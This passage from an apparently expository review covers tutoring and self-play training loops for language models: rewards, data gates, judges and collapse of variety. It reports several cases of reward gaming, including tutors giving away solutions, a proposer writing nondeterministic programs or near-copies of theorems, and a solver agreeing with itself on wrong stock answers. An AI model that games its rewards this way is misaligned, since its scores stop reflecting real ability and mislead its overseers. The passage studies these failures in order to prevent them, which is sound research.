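Training with varied students also made a tutor better at teaching a student with no special preference. That student reached 76.2% accuracy with a tutor trained on four kinds of student, compared with 63.1% with a tutor trained only on its own kind. The trained tutor also helped two student models it had not trained with, although one of them, Gemma-3-1B, still solved only 21.7% of the problems, up from 14.3% with the untrained tutor.

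The researchers also asked 96 high school teachers to compare replies from the two tutors. Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained tutor's reply 79.6% of the time. No human students were tested. Training also made the tutor worse at finding the first mistake in a student's solution, lowering its score from 37.1% to 30.3%.

### Testing on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, set a harder test for the student. They propose three conditions for a reward that favours teaching over telling:

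- **Transfer.** The test uses a new problem with the same structure as the tutored one but different numbers or a different story.
- **Student notes only.** During the test, a placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote. The student keeps only its own side of the conversation.
- **A cost for telling.** The tutor gets a penalty instead of its usual reward if a judge finds that it gave away the solution or said something false.

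Before the tutoring, the student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the new problem 16 times without help. After a conversation of up to 22 turns about the original problem, it attempts the new one another 16 times. If its success rate rises from *p*_pre to *p*_post, the learning gain is

(*p*_post − *p*_pre)/(1 − *p*_pre)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A rise from 25% to 40% gives 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, while a rise from 70% to 85% gives 0.15/0.30 = 0.50. If the success rate falls, the gain is simply the difference. EDUARDO, the training method built on these conditions, also reduces positive rewards when the tutor writes at great length.

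The first two conditions look sufficient, since a tutor gains nothing directly from stating an answer that the student can't see and that belongs to a different problem. To check, Macina and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight tutor four times, removing one condition in each of three runs. The last column shows how often a scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a conversation.

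| Training | Gain on the new problem | Gave away the solution | Preferred to the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No cost for telling | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| No new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The tutor with no penalty for giving away the solution did so about twice as often, but the student's gain hardly changed. The student seems to do equally well whether it works out a method itself or copies the tutor's method into its own turns, where the mask does not hide it. Giving away the solution no longer increased the tutor's reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training did not discourage it.

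The 13% in the third row is misleading because 40% of that tutor's conversations were cut off. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little. The doubling is less likely to be chance. Even with all three conditions, though, the tutor gave away the solution in nearly a third of conversations. A version with 27 billion weights did so in 9%, the same as before training.

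*Sherpa*'s results on penalties appear to conflict with EDUARDO's. When *Sherpa* added a penalty for blocked messages, a small one made no difference to the student's accuracy and a larger one lowered it from 69.0% to 57.5%. But blocked messages in *Sherpa* never reach the student, so telling already wastes a turn. EDUARDO's student reads whatever the tutor writes, and only the penalty discourages telling. The two results are compatible if the tutor needs some deterrent against telling and adding a penalty to an existing deterrent can do harm.

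The simulated gain is also a crude way to compare tutors. Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while every competent tutor fell between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain comes from the student having already tried a similar problem. Macina and colleagues therefore rely on outside benchmarks. On one that uses a different student model, training raised the 27-billion-weight tutor's score for supportive guidance from 0.60 to 0.96.

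The tutor's teaching style changed in ways that follow from the reward. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The tutor also stopped asking the student to work independently. In a classroom, independent work benefits students over many problems, but each training episode ended after one.

### A student that keeps its lessons as notes

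Neither of these students remembers anything after the episode ends. In Liu and Wu's *Teaching the Harness* (2026), the teacher leaves written lessons that last beyond it. They treat the student as a language model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages what it can see and limits how many actions it can take. Their main harness allows ten steps and drops older messages from view. Within these limits, a model that knows how to restock an inventory can still fail by looking up the items one at a time until it runs out of steps.

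Their method, Student-Aware Teaching, works in rounds:

1. The student attempts a set of tasks. The teacher records the failures and forms hypotheses about their causes.
2. The teacher can test these with probes, which are versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as the number of items in the inventory.
3. The teacher writes up to three skills, which are short procedures of no more than 900 characters each.
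4. The student attempts one to four practice tasks with the new skill and again with no skills. The skill enters the library if the student succeeds more often with it.

The weights and the harness never change. A skill is extra text that the student reads before a task, and the student can ignore its advice.

In one run, Qwen3-14B taught the smaller Qwen3-8B. The student had run out of steps on two inventory tasks, so the teacher tested it on inventories of different sizes. The student succeeded with two items and failed with five or more. The teacher then wrote a skill that begins by fetching all stock levels in one query. The student passed three of four practice tasks with this skill and none without it. By the end of the run, it succeeded in 91.67% of inventory attempts, compared with 8.33% for an untaught student.

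In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison teacher used the same procedure for writing and testing skills and had access to records of the student's failed attempts, but it kept no profile and ran no probes. The table shows success rates (%) on new tasks of the same kinds.

| Run | No skills | Teacher without a profile | Student-aware teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
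| 1 | 79.17 | 75.83 | 85.83 |
| 2 | 77.50 | 85.00 | 87.50 |
| 3 | 70.83 | 86.67 | 87.50 |
| 4 | 72.50 | 76.67 | 85.00 |
| Mean | 75.00 | 81.04 | 86.46 |

The student-aware teacher did better in all four runs, but the margins varied widely. Each run tested 60 tasks twice, so the 0.83-point gap in the third run amounts to one attempt out of 120. The advantage was largest on inventory and command-line tasks, where the student had to cover everything within a limited number of steps. The teacher without a profile did slightly better on arithmetic, where the student mostly needed the right formula.

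Several controls suggest that information about the student matters. Liu and Wu gave some teachers a false profile, which described the student either as a top model that hardly needed to worry about step limits or as a tiny one that needed constant help. None of the 48 skills these teachers wrote passed the admission test. Liu and Wu also swapped libraries between two students. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 93.3% of the time with its own library and 83.3% with the one written for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 79.2% without skills.

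The teacher may not need to be told to think about the student. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed language models a learner's route through a map and asked them to reveal one connection that would help it find a better route. Most models' choices were already consistent with working out what the learner didn't know. Asking them first to list connections the learner might be missing did not reliably improve their teaching. Unlike a probe, that exercise gave the models no new information. In the one run where Liu and Wu removed parts of their method, success fell from 87.5% to 83.3% without the most detailed probes, and by the same amount without the hypotheses.

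A separate teacher may not always be necessary either. In a small exploratory test, the student's success rate rose from 72.22% to 81.94% when it used skills it had written from its own failures. With skills from Claude Sonnet 5 instead, the rate rose to 83.33%, which is one more success in 72 attempts.

### After the teacher has gone

To test whether the lessons last, Liu and Wu saved three of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's libraries and tested the student without a teacher. Compared with having no skills, the student scored an average of 5.6 points higher when it chose skills from a menu, 8.6 points higher when a program matched skills to the task type, and 11.1 points higher when it received the whole library. The tasks were new but came from the same generators as the practice tasks, so the gains show that the student could reuse the procedures but don't show whether they would help with unfamiliar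 work.

The best way to deliver the skills depended on the student. Qwen3-8B never picked a skill from the menu in 120 attempts and gained nothing, but the same library added 15 points when the harness supplied the skills automatically. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 8.3 points when it chose skills itself and lost 14.2 when it received all of them. The admission test can't detect this problem because it tries each skill alone. It was also lenient, admitting eight of the twelve student-aware skills with complete records based on a single practice task.

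Not every student benefited. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 11.7% of attempts with or without teaching, and none of the skills written for it passed the admission test. GPT-5.4-Mini succeeded in 88.9% of attempts without teaching and 90.6% with either kind of teacher. When Liu and Wu tried the method in four widely used harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, it added 1.0 to 5.2 points compared with having no skills.

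## Deciding what the student may train on

Liu and Wu's admission test for new skills is a data gate. Their student's weights never change, so removing a bad skill from the library undoes the harm. A bad lesson is much harder to undo when training changes the weights, so the gate matters more there.

The gate decides which tasks the student may train on, while the reward determines how training on those tasks changes the student. Pu and colleagues varied the gate and the rewards separately to test whether a good enough reward makes the gate unnecessary. The reasoning is that a bad task would earn the student little reward and so have little influence.

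### Seven combinations of gate and reward

The Python puzzle loop used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The strict gate required each program to run and give the same output twice. With the gate off, every puzzle the software could read went into the training pool.

The solver earned either a grounded reward, for matching the interpreter's output, or a self-agreement reward, which didn't use the interpreter. The self-agreement reward for an answer was the share of the solver's 16 answers that were the same as it, so an answer that appeared six times earned 6/16, or 0.375. The proposer always earned one minus the solver's pass rate, which was measured against the interpreter's output in some runs and against the output the proposer had claimed in others.

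Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language they designed, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, `ADD(MUL(x, 2), y)` gives 11 when *x* is 4 and *y* is 3. Every valid program has exactly one output, and the model had never seen the language. The table shows accuracy for the seven combinations they ran, out of eight possible.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Small language |
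|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Strict | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Interpreter | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Its own claims | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claims | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claims | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

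In Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate, while every run without it collapsed. With the gate on, training the solver on self-agreement instead of true answers lowered performance by only four percentage points. These runs still had outside help, because the gate used the interpreter to reject bad programs.

Even the grounded reward failed in Python without the gate. The proposer began writing programs whose output can change from one run to the next, such as ones that print a set, which has no fixed order. Matching the interpreter's output was then partly luck.

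The small language rules out this kind of ambiguity. In that language, solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to their starting accuracy without the gate, but those with a self-agreement reward still got much worse. Self-agreement therefore causes a separate collapse, even when every valid program has a definite answer.

The small language gives weaker evidence that the gate helps the student learn. Pu and colleagues count a score of 0.60 as learning and 0.58 as staying at the baseline, a difference of only three questions on the 150-question test.

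### How agreement replaces correctness

Suppose a program prints a set of three letters, and the solver makes 16 attempts to predict the output. Six answers give one order, five give another and five give a third. The first six earn 0.375 each and the other ten earn 0.3125 each, so training makes the most common order more likely. Next time, nine answers may agree, and eventually all 16 will. Each answer then earns the maximum reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer change the solver.

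The same thing can happen with a program that has a definite output. But correct traces of such a program all give the same answer, while the solver's mistakes tend to differ. The most common answer is therefore more likely to be right, which is probably why self-agreement worked behind the strict gate. An ambiguous program has no correct answer for the solver's attempts to agree on.

The easiest way for a solver to agree with itself every time is to give a stock answer that ignores the program. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's self-agreement reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 updates, so the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. Bad tasks then received higher rewards than good ones. R-Zero's filter also measures only agreement, so it offers less protection than an interpreter.

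When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, the solver collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used the interpreter's answers. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver reached a consensus more quickly. This seems hard to reconcile with their other claim, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The interpreter-based reward may instead favour programs the solver gets wrong, and so steer the proposer towards tasks where the solver agrees on a wrong answer. Both runs ended near zero, but the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the gate on.

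### Letting some rejected tasks through

Pu and colleagues also tried a leaky gate, which let in a fixed share of the tasks it would normally reject. When most proposed tasks are bad, even a small leak can make them a large share of the training pool. If 90 of 100 proposed tasks are bad, a 5% leak lets in four or five of them alongside the ten good ones, so nearly a third of the pool is bad.

In these runs, neither agent's reward used the interpreter. A 5% leak raised the gap between reward and accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the output-prediction test was 0.668, close to the 0.674 reached without a leak. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak.

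The problem was slower to show on a broader test that mixed several kinds of question. With a 40% leak, the student scored 0.329 on it, slightly above its starting score of 0.313 but far below the 0.619 it reached with the strict gate. A researcher who saw only the 0.329 might have thought the student was holding steady.

Pu and colleagues cite other work in which training on a fixed set of tasks tolerated considerable noise. In one case, the student kept most of its improvement with a checker whose error rate was as high as 15%. But in a loop, bad tasks also change the proposer, which may then write more of them.

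Good tasks also became scarce late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks passed the strict gate and entered the pool. To see whether a looser gate would help at that stage, Pu and colleagues trained a student with the strict gate for 150 updates and then introduced a 5% leak. The student kept pace with one trained without the leak until update 400, but by update 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the other student.

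This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which a 5% leak from the start barely reduced accuracy. A leak may be more damaging when it begins later, or the results may vary from run to run. All the experiments used one model with four billion weights, so other loops may not collapse at the same thresholds.

### SOAR as a test case

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, and that no reward they tested is enough without one. SOAR looks like a counterexample. Its gate checks only a question's format and whether mathematical software can read the answer, yet its students improved even though less than a third of the promotion questions had a fully correct answer. Sundaram and colleagues report that Claude judged 31% of these questions ambiguous and found arithmetic errors in another 25%.

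One important difference is that SOAR's teacher earns nothing for an ambiguous question unless the set it belongs to helps the student with real problems. Teachers rewarded for difficulty were less reliable even though they had the same format check, so the reward mattered.

SOAR also limits the damage a bad lesson can do by discarding each trained copy of the student after about ten updates, unless it promotes that copy. Pu and colleagues' student kept the effects of all its updates, up to 700 of them.

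Promotion, which depends on recent gains, is a second check. An interpreter checks each task before the student sees it, while SOAR judges a whole set of 64 questions by its effect on a temporary copy of the student, so SOAR can accept a set with many wrong answers. Teachers trained without promotions wrote less useful questions, but this doesn't show that promotion prevents collapse, because their students still returned to their earlier weights after every step.

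Wrong answers are probably also less harmful in SOAR than under a self-agreement reward. SOAR's answer key is fixed before the student starts. If the answer in the key is 50 and the student never gives it, all its attempts count as wrong, and it learns little from them beyond the right format. A self-agreement reward favours the student's most common answer, right or wrong. When Sundaram and colleagues gave the questions to fresh students, these students also practised on real problems, and their mistakes could not influence the questions.

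SOAR therefore contradicts the claim that every loop must check whether each task is valid. But it is consistent with the broader claim that something outside the two agents must block bad lessons before their effects become permanent. An experiment that removed the resets but kept SOAR's reward would help show which safeguard matters most.

### Correct tasks that teach little

A strict gate can establish that a task has a right answer, but not that it is worth the student's time. Liang and colleagues add a simple test of usefulness to their gate by admitting a demonstration only when the current student fails and the teacher succeeds. *CompassPlay* (2026) doesn't change the gate, but rewards the proposer based on an estimate of how much each task would help the student.

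The method starts with a few reference problems that represent what the student should learn. For each new task with a verified solution, it calculates how the solver's weights would have to change to make that solution more likely. It then compares this direction, the gradient, with the gradient for the reference problems:

reward = (*g*_task · *g*_ref) / (|*g*_task| |*g*_ref|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). A task with gradient (6, 8) gets a reward of 1, while one with gradient (4, −3) gets 0. If the solver solves each task half the time, a difficulty reward would treat them as equally good.

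*CompassPlay* compares this reward with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, using the same programming model, tasks and gate. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs, the average score on programming tests was 58.4% with the new reward and 56.9% with the difficulty reward. On mathematics the scores were 50.4% and 47.7%, but results varied a lot between runs. A single run that did not reward the proposer reached 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward may have added nothing there.

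In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for the proof checker Lean. It saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the method used that theorem's proof as the reference. The proposer could now get a high reward by copying the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, and many differed only in the names of their variables. Lean accepted their proofs because renaming the variables in a theorem doesn't make it false. In early trials by Sundaram and colleagues, teachers that were shown example questions also often copied them.

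To fix this, *CompassPlay* multiplied the reward by one minus the similarity of the two theorems' wording. In a single run of each version, the solver proved as many target theorems with this change as with a difficulty reward, and used 40% fewer processor-hours.

The method also takes less computation than measuring progress directly. A run of 200 steps used 95 processor-hours, while 20 steps of a SOAR-style system took 109 and gave lower scores. However, this comparison relies on a single run of a reimplementation, because no public version of SOAR was available. SOAR's own experiments also ran for up to 200 steps. *CompassPlay* depends on a verifier because it needs a correct solution to calculate each gradient.

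### When the judge is part of the loop

For a travel plan or a short story, one judge often has to provide both the reward and the gate, so a flaw in that judge can affect both.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model with three billion weights, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores questions and answers from 1 to 10 according to written rules. A contradictory question should get 1 to 3, an ambiguous one 4 to 7, and a clear one 8 to 10. A question enters the training pool only if its score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.7.

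The proposer's reward is the average of this quality score, a difficulty score and a score for correct formatting. Difficulty is one minus the average score of the solver's answers. Suppose an unsolvable question gets 0.2 for quality, 0.9 for difficulty and 1 for format, for a reward of 0.70. A good question that the solver finds easy might get 0.9, 0.2 and 1, which also averages 0.70. The proposer would earn the same reward for both questions, but the gate would keep the unsolvable one away from the solver.

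The judge receives its full reward for giving exactly one score in the required format, whether or not the score is accurate. Its judgements can still change during training because it shares weights with the other two roles. If its scores drifted upwards, the solver would receive higher rewards and more questions would pass the gate, and both changes would look like progress. Chen and colleagues treat steady growth in the number of accepted questions as a sign of quality, but the judge decides which questions to accept.

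Outside tests give better evidence. The best version started from 967 existing questions without their answers and raised the average score on 22 benchmarks from 55.3 to 59.9. When Chen and colleagues removed the quality gate, the average was 56.2. Most of the loss was on the eight benchmarks unrelated to the starting questions, where the score fell from 44.0 to 33.1. On the others it fell by only about one point.

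Freezing the judge's role lowered the overall average to 57.2, even though training rewards the judge only for the format of its responses. One reason may be that the software assigns a neutral score when it can't read the judge's response, which gives the other roles no useful information.

J-Zero trains its judge to distinguish better answers from worse ones, using pairs that Chu and colleagues label according to how the models produced the answers. If the judge's highest-scoring answer were instead labelled good and its lowest-scoring one bad, a judge that favoured long answers would learn to favour them more. In some pairs, the solver's answer is labelled better than the challenger's. For others, the models divide a task into three to five parts, answer each part and combine the results, and the combined answer is labelled better than the solver's direct answer to the whole task.

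If the judge gives the supposedly better answer a score of *J*₊ and the other *J*₋, its training loss is

−log σ(*J*₊ − *J*₋), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

Scores of 1.0 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.44. If the judge reverses the scores, the loss is 1.04, and training pushes the judge to change the order.

This works only if the labels are usually right. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 pick the better answer in each pair. Its picks matched 87.9% of the labels for pairs of solver and challenger answers at first, and about 66% later. For the divided tasks, they matched only 21.1% of the labels in the first iteration, presumably because the solver was not yet good enough at the separate parts. That figure passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so by Claude's assessment only about 55% of the labels were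 right at the start, barely better than chance.

However, the judge started as an existing reward model with eight billion weights that could already rank answers well. The table shows the gain from training the judge further when the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
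| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the gain came without training the judge, especially on tasks with checkable answers. Results with frozen and trained judges were close for the first three iterations. After that, results with the frozen judge levelled off, while those with the trained judge kept improving through the tenth. This supports the idea that the student eventually learns little more from a fixed judge. But the benefit may depend on the student, since J-Zero raised the combined average only from 30.6 to 31.7 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

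A trained judge could still learn to reward style instead of better content, because answers assembled from several parts may be longer or more elaborate. Chu and colleagues tested the judge on RM-Bench, a separate collection of answer pairs. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs, where the worse answer looks more polished, and fell slightly on easy pairs, where the better answer does. The judge therefore seems to have become less susceptible to surface style, but a fixed collection of pairs can't show how it would respond to a student that trained much longer against its scores.

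### Four teachers and a coding student

A judge may also favour its own writing, which is a particular problem when models compete to be the teacher. *Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026) avoids this by using software tests to compare Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Grok and Gemini. Each model writes programs for the same problems, and only programs that pass hidden tests can be used to train the student.

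All four solved at least 99% of the easier problems after up to two chances to correct their mistakes. On 150 harder ones, Gemini solved 115, Claude 104, Codex 103 and Grok 75. The tests removed any bias towards a model's own style, but technical problems could still affect the scores. Grok returned no usable code for 41 problems, and Kim couldn't always tell whether the connection or the model was the cause. Grok solved 69% of the 109 problems for which it returned code.

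Training the student to copy the verified solutions did not help it. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion weights scored 76.7% on an easier test before training, and between 69.3% and 74.0% after training on solutions from Claude, Codex or Grok. It scored 72.7% after training on all three sets combined. Gemini took part only in the ranking. A larger student also got worse. Every solution had passed its tests, as the gate required, but correct programs were not enough to improve a student that could already program.

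Reinforcement learning worked better than copying on harder problems, but the numbers are small. The untrained student solved 4 of 68 test problems, compared with 2 after copying the combined solutions and between 5 and 6 during reinforcement learning. Kim argues that teachers should therefore jointly build problems with reliable tests instead of pooling answers to copy. The experiment gives limited support for this, because the reinforcement learning used public competition problems and none of the teachers' solutions. The teaching was also one-way, since the student's results never changed what the four models produced.

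## Why loops narrow over many rounds

A data gate checks tasks one at a time, so a hundred near-copies of one good puzzle can all pass. The collection can then become steadily less varied even if every task in it is valid.

The narrowing starts with the rewards. Suppose a proposer's questions about number sequences earn 0.45 on average and its geometry questions earn 0.35. Training makes sequence questions more likely, so the next batch contains fewer geometry questions and fewer chances to find a good one. The reward for sequence questions falls as the solver gets better at them, but the proposer can often restore the difficulty by changing the numbers or adding a step, which is easier than learning to write good geometry questions.

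The solver's answers also become less varied. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* that a reward for correct answers is the same whether a solver always uses one correct method or uses ten. Training strengthens whichever methods come up most often, and the others become rare. The proposer's rewards then depend on a solver with fewer ways of answering, while the solver practises on fewer kinds of question.

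The usual measure of this concentration is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible choices and *p* is the probability of each. If a proposer opens its questions in four ways and uses them equally often, the entropy is 1.39. If it uses one opening 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.17. For a language model, researchers average this over the tokens it writes.

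Entropy measures freedom in choosing words, so it can be high even when differently worded questions mean the same thing. The Vendi score, which Sundaram and colleagues used to compare SOAR's teachers, is based on how similar the finished questions are in meaning. In the simplest case, where any two questions are either equivalent or unrelated, it equals exp(*H*), where *p* is now the share of questions of each kind. A hundred questions divided equally among four kinds score 4. If 97 are of one kind and one is of each of the other three, the score is about 1.2.

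### Falling entropy

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tracked entropy in Absolute Zero, where a Python interpreter supplies the answers. Entropy fell during training in models with three and seven billion weights. In the smaller model, it stayed higher when they trained only the solver role, not the proposer role. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the weights. But fewer updates of any kind might have slowed the fall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback between the roles.

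Lower entropy is not always harmful. The trained models solved more problems than the untrained ones when they had only a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the untrained models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real difference would make sense if training had made common solutions more frequent and rare ones rarer. Chae and colleagues also tried a proposer reward that peaks at a 50% pass rate, like R-Zero's. It hardly changed entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

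Entropy can also fall without a loop. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers, and its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 updates. In a loop, a model that has narrowed like this may also write the next set of lessons.

### Old questions in new words

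R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round questions by the mathematical task they set. Three kinds of task made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero, which groups questions by wording, had split the largest kind into 22 groups. This weakens the penalty, which grows with group size. If one kind made up 30% of a batch, the penalty on each question of that kind would be 0.30 if they were all grouped together, but only about 0.014 if they were split into 22 equal groups.

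Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe the same problem in terms of skills. A question about chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about vehicles and wheels, but a student can solve both with the same pair of equations. They also found that themes return in later rounds, because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch. GPT-4o judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions equivalent to an earlier one at the start of the comparison, and 84% by the end. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell over the same period, so a researcher watching it would have thought variety was improving.

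Other common measures can mislead too. In the runs by Dineen and colleagues, the proposer's entropy and Vendi score stopped changing after the second round. A measure of shared wording stayed flat throughout, and so did the share of questions that were far in meaning from any earlier one. Yu and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words and found that R-Zero's score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 updates. The score later rose, but mainly because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more word pairs even if their meaning is the same.

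### Remembering earlier questions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's basic loop and adds a memory:

1. A coding model translates each new question into a short Python program that would solve it, using general names such as *x* in place of chickens. Another model turns the program into a list of numbers.
2. The system compares these numbers with those for all the questions that passed the gate in earlier rounds. It records the highest similarity, *s*_max, and the average similarity, *s*_mean.
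3. It subtracts a penalty from the challenger's reward, in addition to the usual penalty for repetition within the batch, which now also compares programs.
4. The solver trains on a mixture of new questions and questions from memory, with the old ones making up 30%.

The memory penalty is

½ max(0, *s*_max − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *s*_mean − 0.25)

If a question's closest match has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The maximum score for difficulty here is 0.5, so the penalty would cancel half of that. The penalty includes the average because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to a crowded topic.

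Over five rounds, R-Diverse kept improving while R-Zero peaked and then declined. Removing the whole memory component lowered the final score from 52.6 to 49.6, and comparing questions by wording instead of programs lowered it to 50.5. The gain was much smaller when Li, Huang and colleagues ran the method themselves. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Li, He and colleagues | Li, Huang and colleagues |
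|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| R-Diverse | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| R-Quest | – | 51.6 |

The two groups got different scores even for the untrained model, so their testing conditions clearly differed. But R-Diverse beat R-Zero by 3.5 points in one study and 0.7 in the other, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Invalid questions are another possible cause of R-Zero's decline, besides narrowing. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, when 27.6% of the questions that passed the gate were valid. To test whether this mattered, they trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first scored 46.5 and the second 49.9.

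Their own system, R-Quest, therefore deals with both problems. Before the loop begins, the solver learns to reject invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. During the loop, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others chosen at random from the batch. The proposer earns nothing for a question if any of the eight sets the same kind of task. If a share *p* of the batch is of that kind, the chance of passing is about

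(1 − *p*)⁸

which is 43% for a kind that makes up 10% of the batch and 6% for one that makes up 30%. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.8 points above the untrained model, while R-Zero was 11.6 points below it. R-Quest has no memory of earlier rounds, so a long memory may not be essential if the check within each batch is good enough.

*Prism*, the system described in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, remembers topics instead of individual questions. It first sorts about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 groups by meaning. It then counts how often the proposer's questions fall into each group, with older questions counting for less, and multiplies the reward for difficulty by

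1 + 5 exp(−*n*/*n̄*)

where *n* is the count for the question's group and *n̄* is the average count. A question in an unvisited group earns six times its ordinary reward, and one in a group with three times the average count earns 1.25 times. Because this multiplies the reward for difficulty, a question that is too easy or too hard still earns nothing. Prism scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, a set of American competition problems, and had the best score on six of seven tests. However, it also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver, so the topic map may not account for the whole gain.

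### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues restrict the words the proposer can use and leave its reward unchanged. For each batch, their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens, apart from a few needed for formatting. If the proposer has learned to start with "Consider the sequence" and the token "sequence" is blocked, it has to write something else. The next batch has a different set of blocked tokens, so learning one substitute phrase doesn't help for long.

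The best version raised an eight-billion-weight solver's average score to 43.8% after five rounds, compared with 39.4% with ordinary R-Zero and 38.9% before training. For a four-billion-weight model, blocking 15% of the tokens raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. Scores on some of the competition tests varied by several points between runs, so the one-point gain is uncertain.

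Random restrictions could make questions look more varied by making some of them nonsensical. To test for this, the researchers kept only the last-round questions from the larger models for which GPT-5-mini's answer matched the recorded one. A new four-billion-weight student trained on the dropout questions averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. The Vendi score was also higher among questions that another OpenAI model judged well posed. This is good evidence that the questions were better and not just harder to understand.

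Raising the proposer's sampling temperature is a simpler way to add variety, but at 1.5 or more, the proposer couldn't write enough valid questions to finish the first round. Vocabulary dropout has limits too, and lowered the solver's average by 1.4 points when the larger model wrote questions for the smaller one.

### Rewarding unusual reasoning

EVOL-RL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, protects variety in the solver's answers. It uses a fixed set of human-written problems and no proposer, so it tests only one side of the loop. The solver writes a group of answers to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. A program then measures how similar the written reasoning is, and the rewards are:

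- between 0.5 and 1 for an answer that agrees with the majority
- between −1 and −0.5 for one that disagrees
- −1 for one in the wrong format.

Within each range, more unusual reasoning gets a higher reward, but an unusual answer can't get a higher reward than a majority answer just by being different. If every answer agrees, ordinary GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, but here solutions with unusual reasoning still get a positive advantage.

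A mathematical argument supports this approach in a simpler setting, where the system knows which answers are correct. The solver maximizes its average reward plus *λ* times the average difference between two of its solutions. If *D* is the largest possible difference and *λ* is below 1/(2*D*), the best strategy produces only correct solutions and uses every correct method. Without the difference term, using a single correct method scores as well as using all of them.

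In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the 2024 AIME problems without their answers and was then tested on the 2025 problems. Before training, it solved 5.5% of the test problems with one attempt and 30.0% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on majority votes alone, a method called TTRL, lowered these rates to 4.6% and 18.5%. EVOL-RL raised them to 17.1% and 42.0%.

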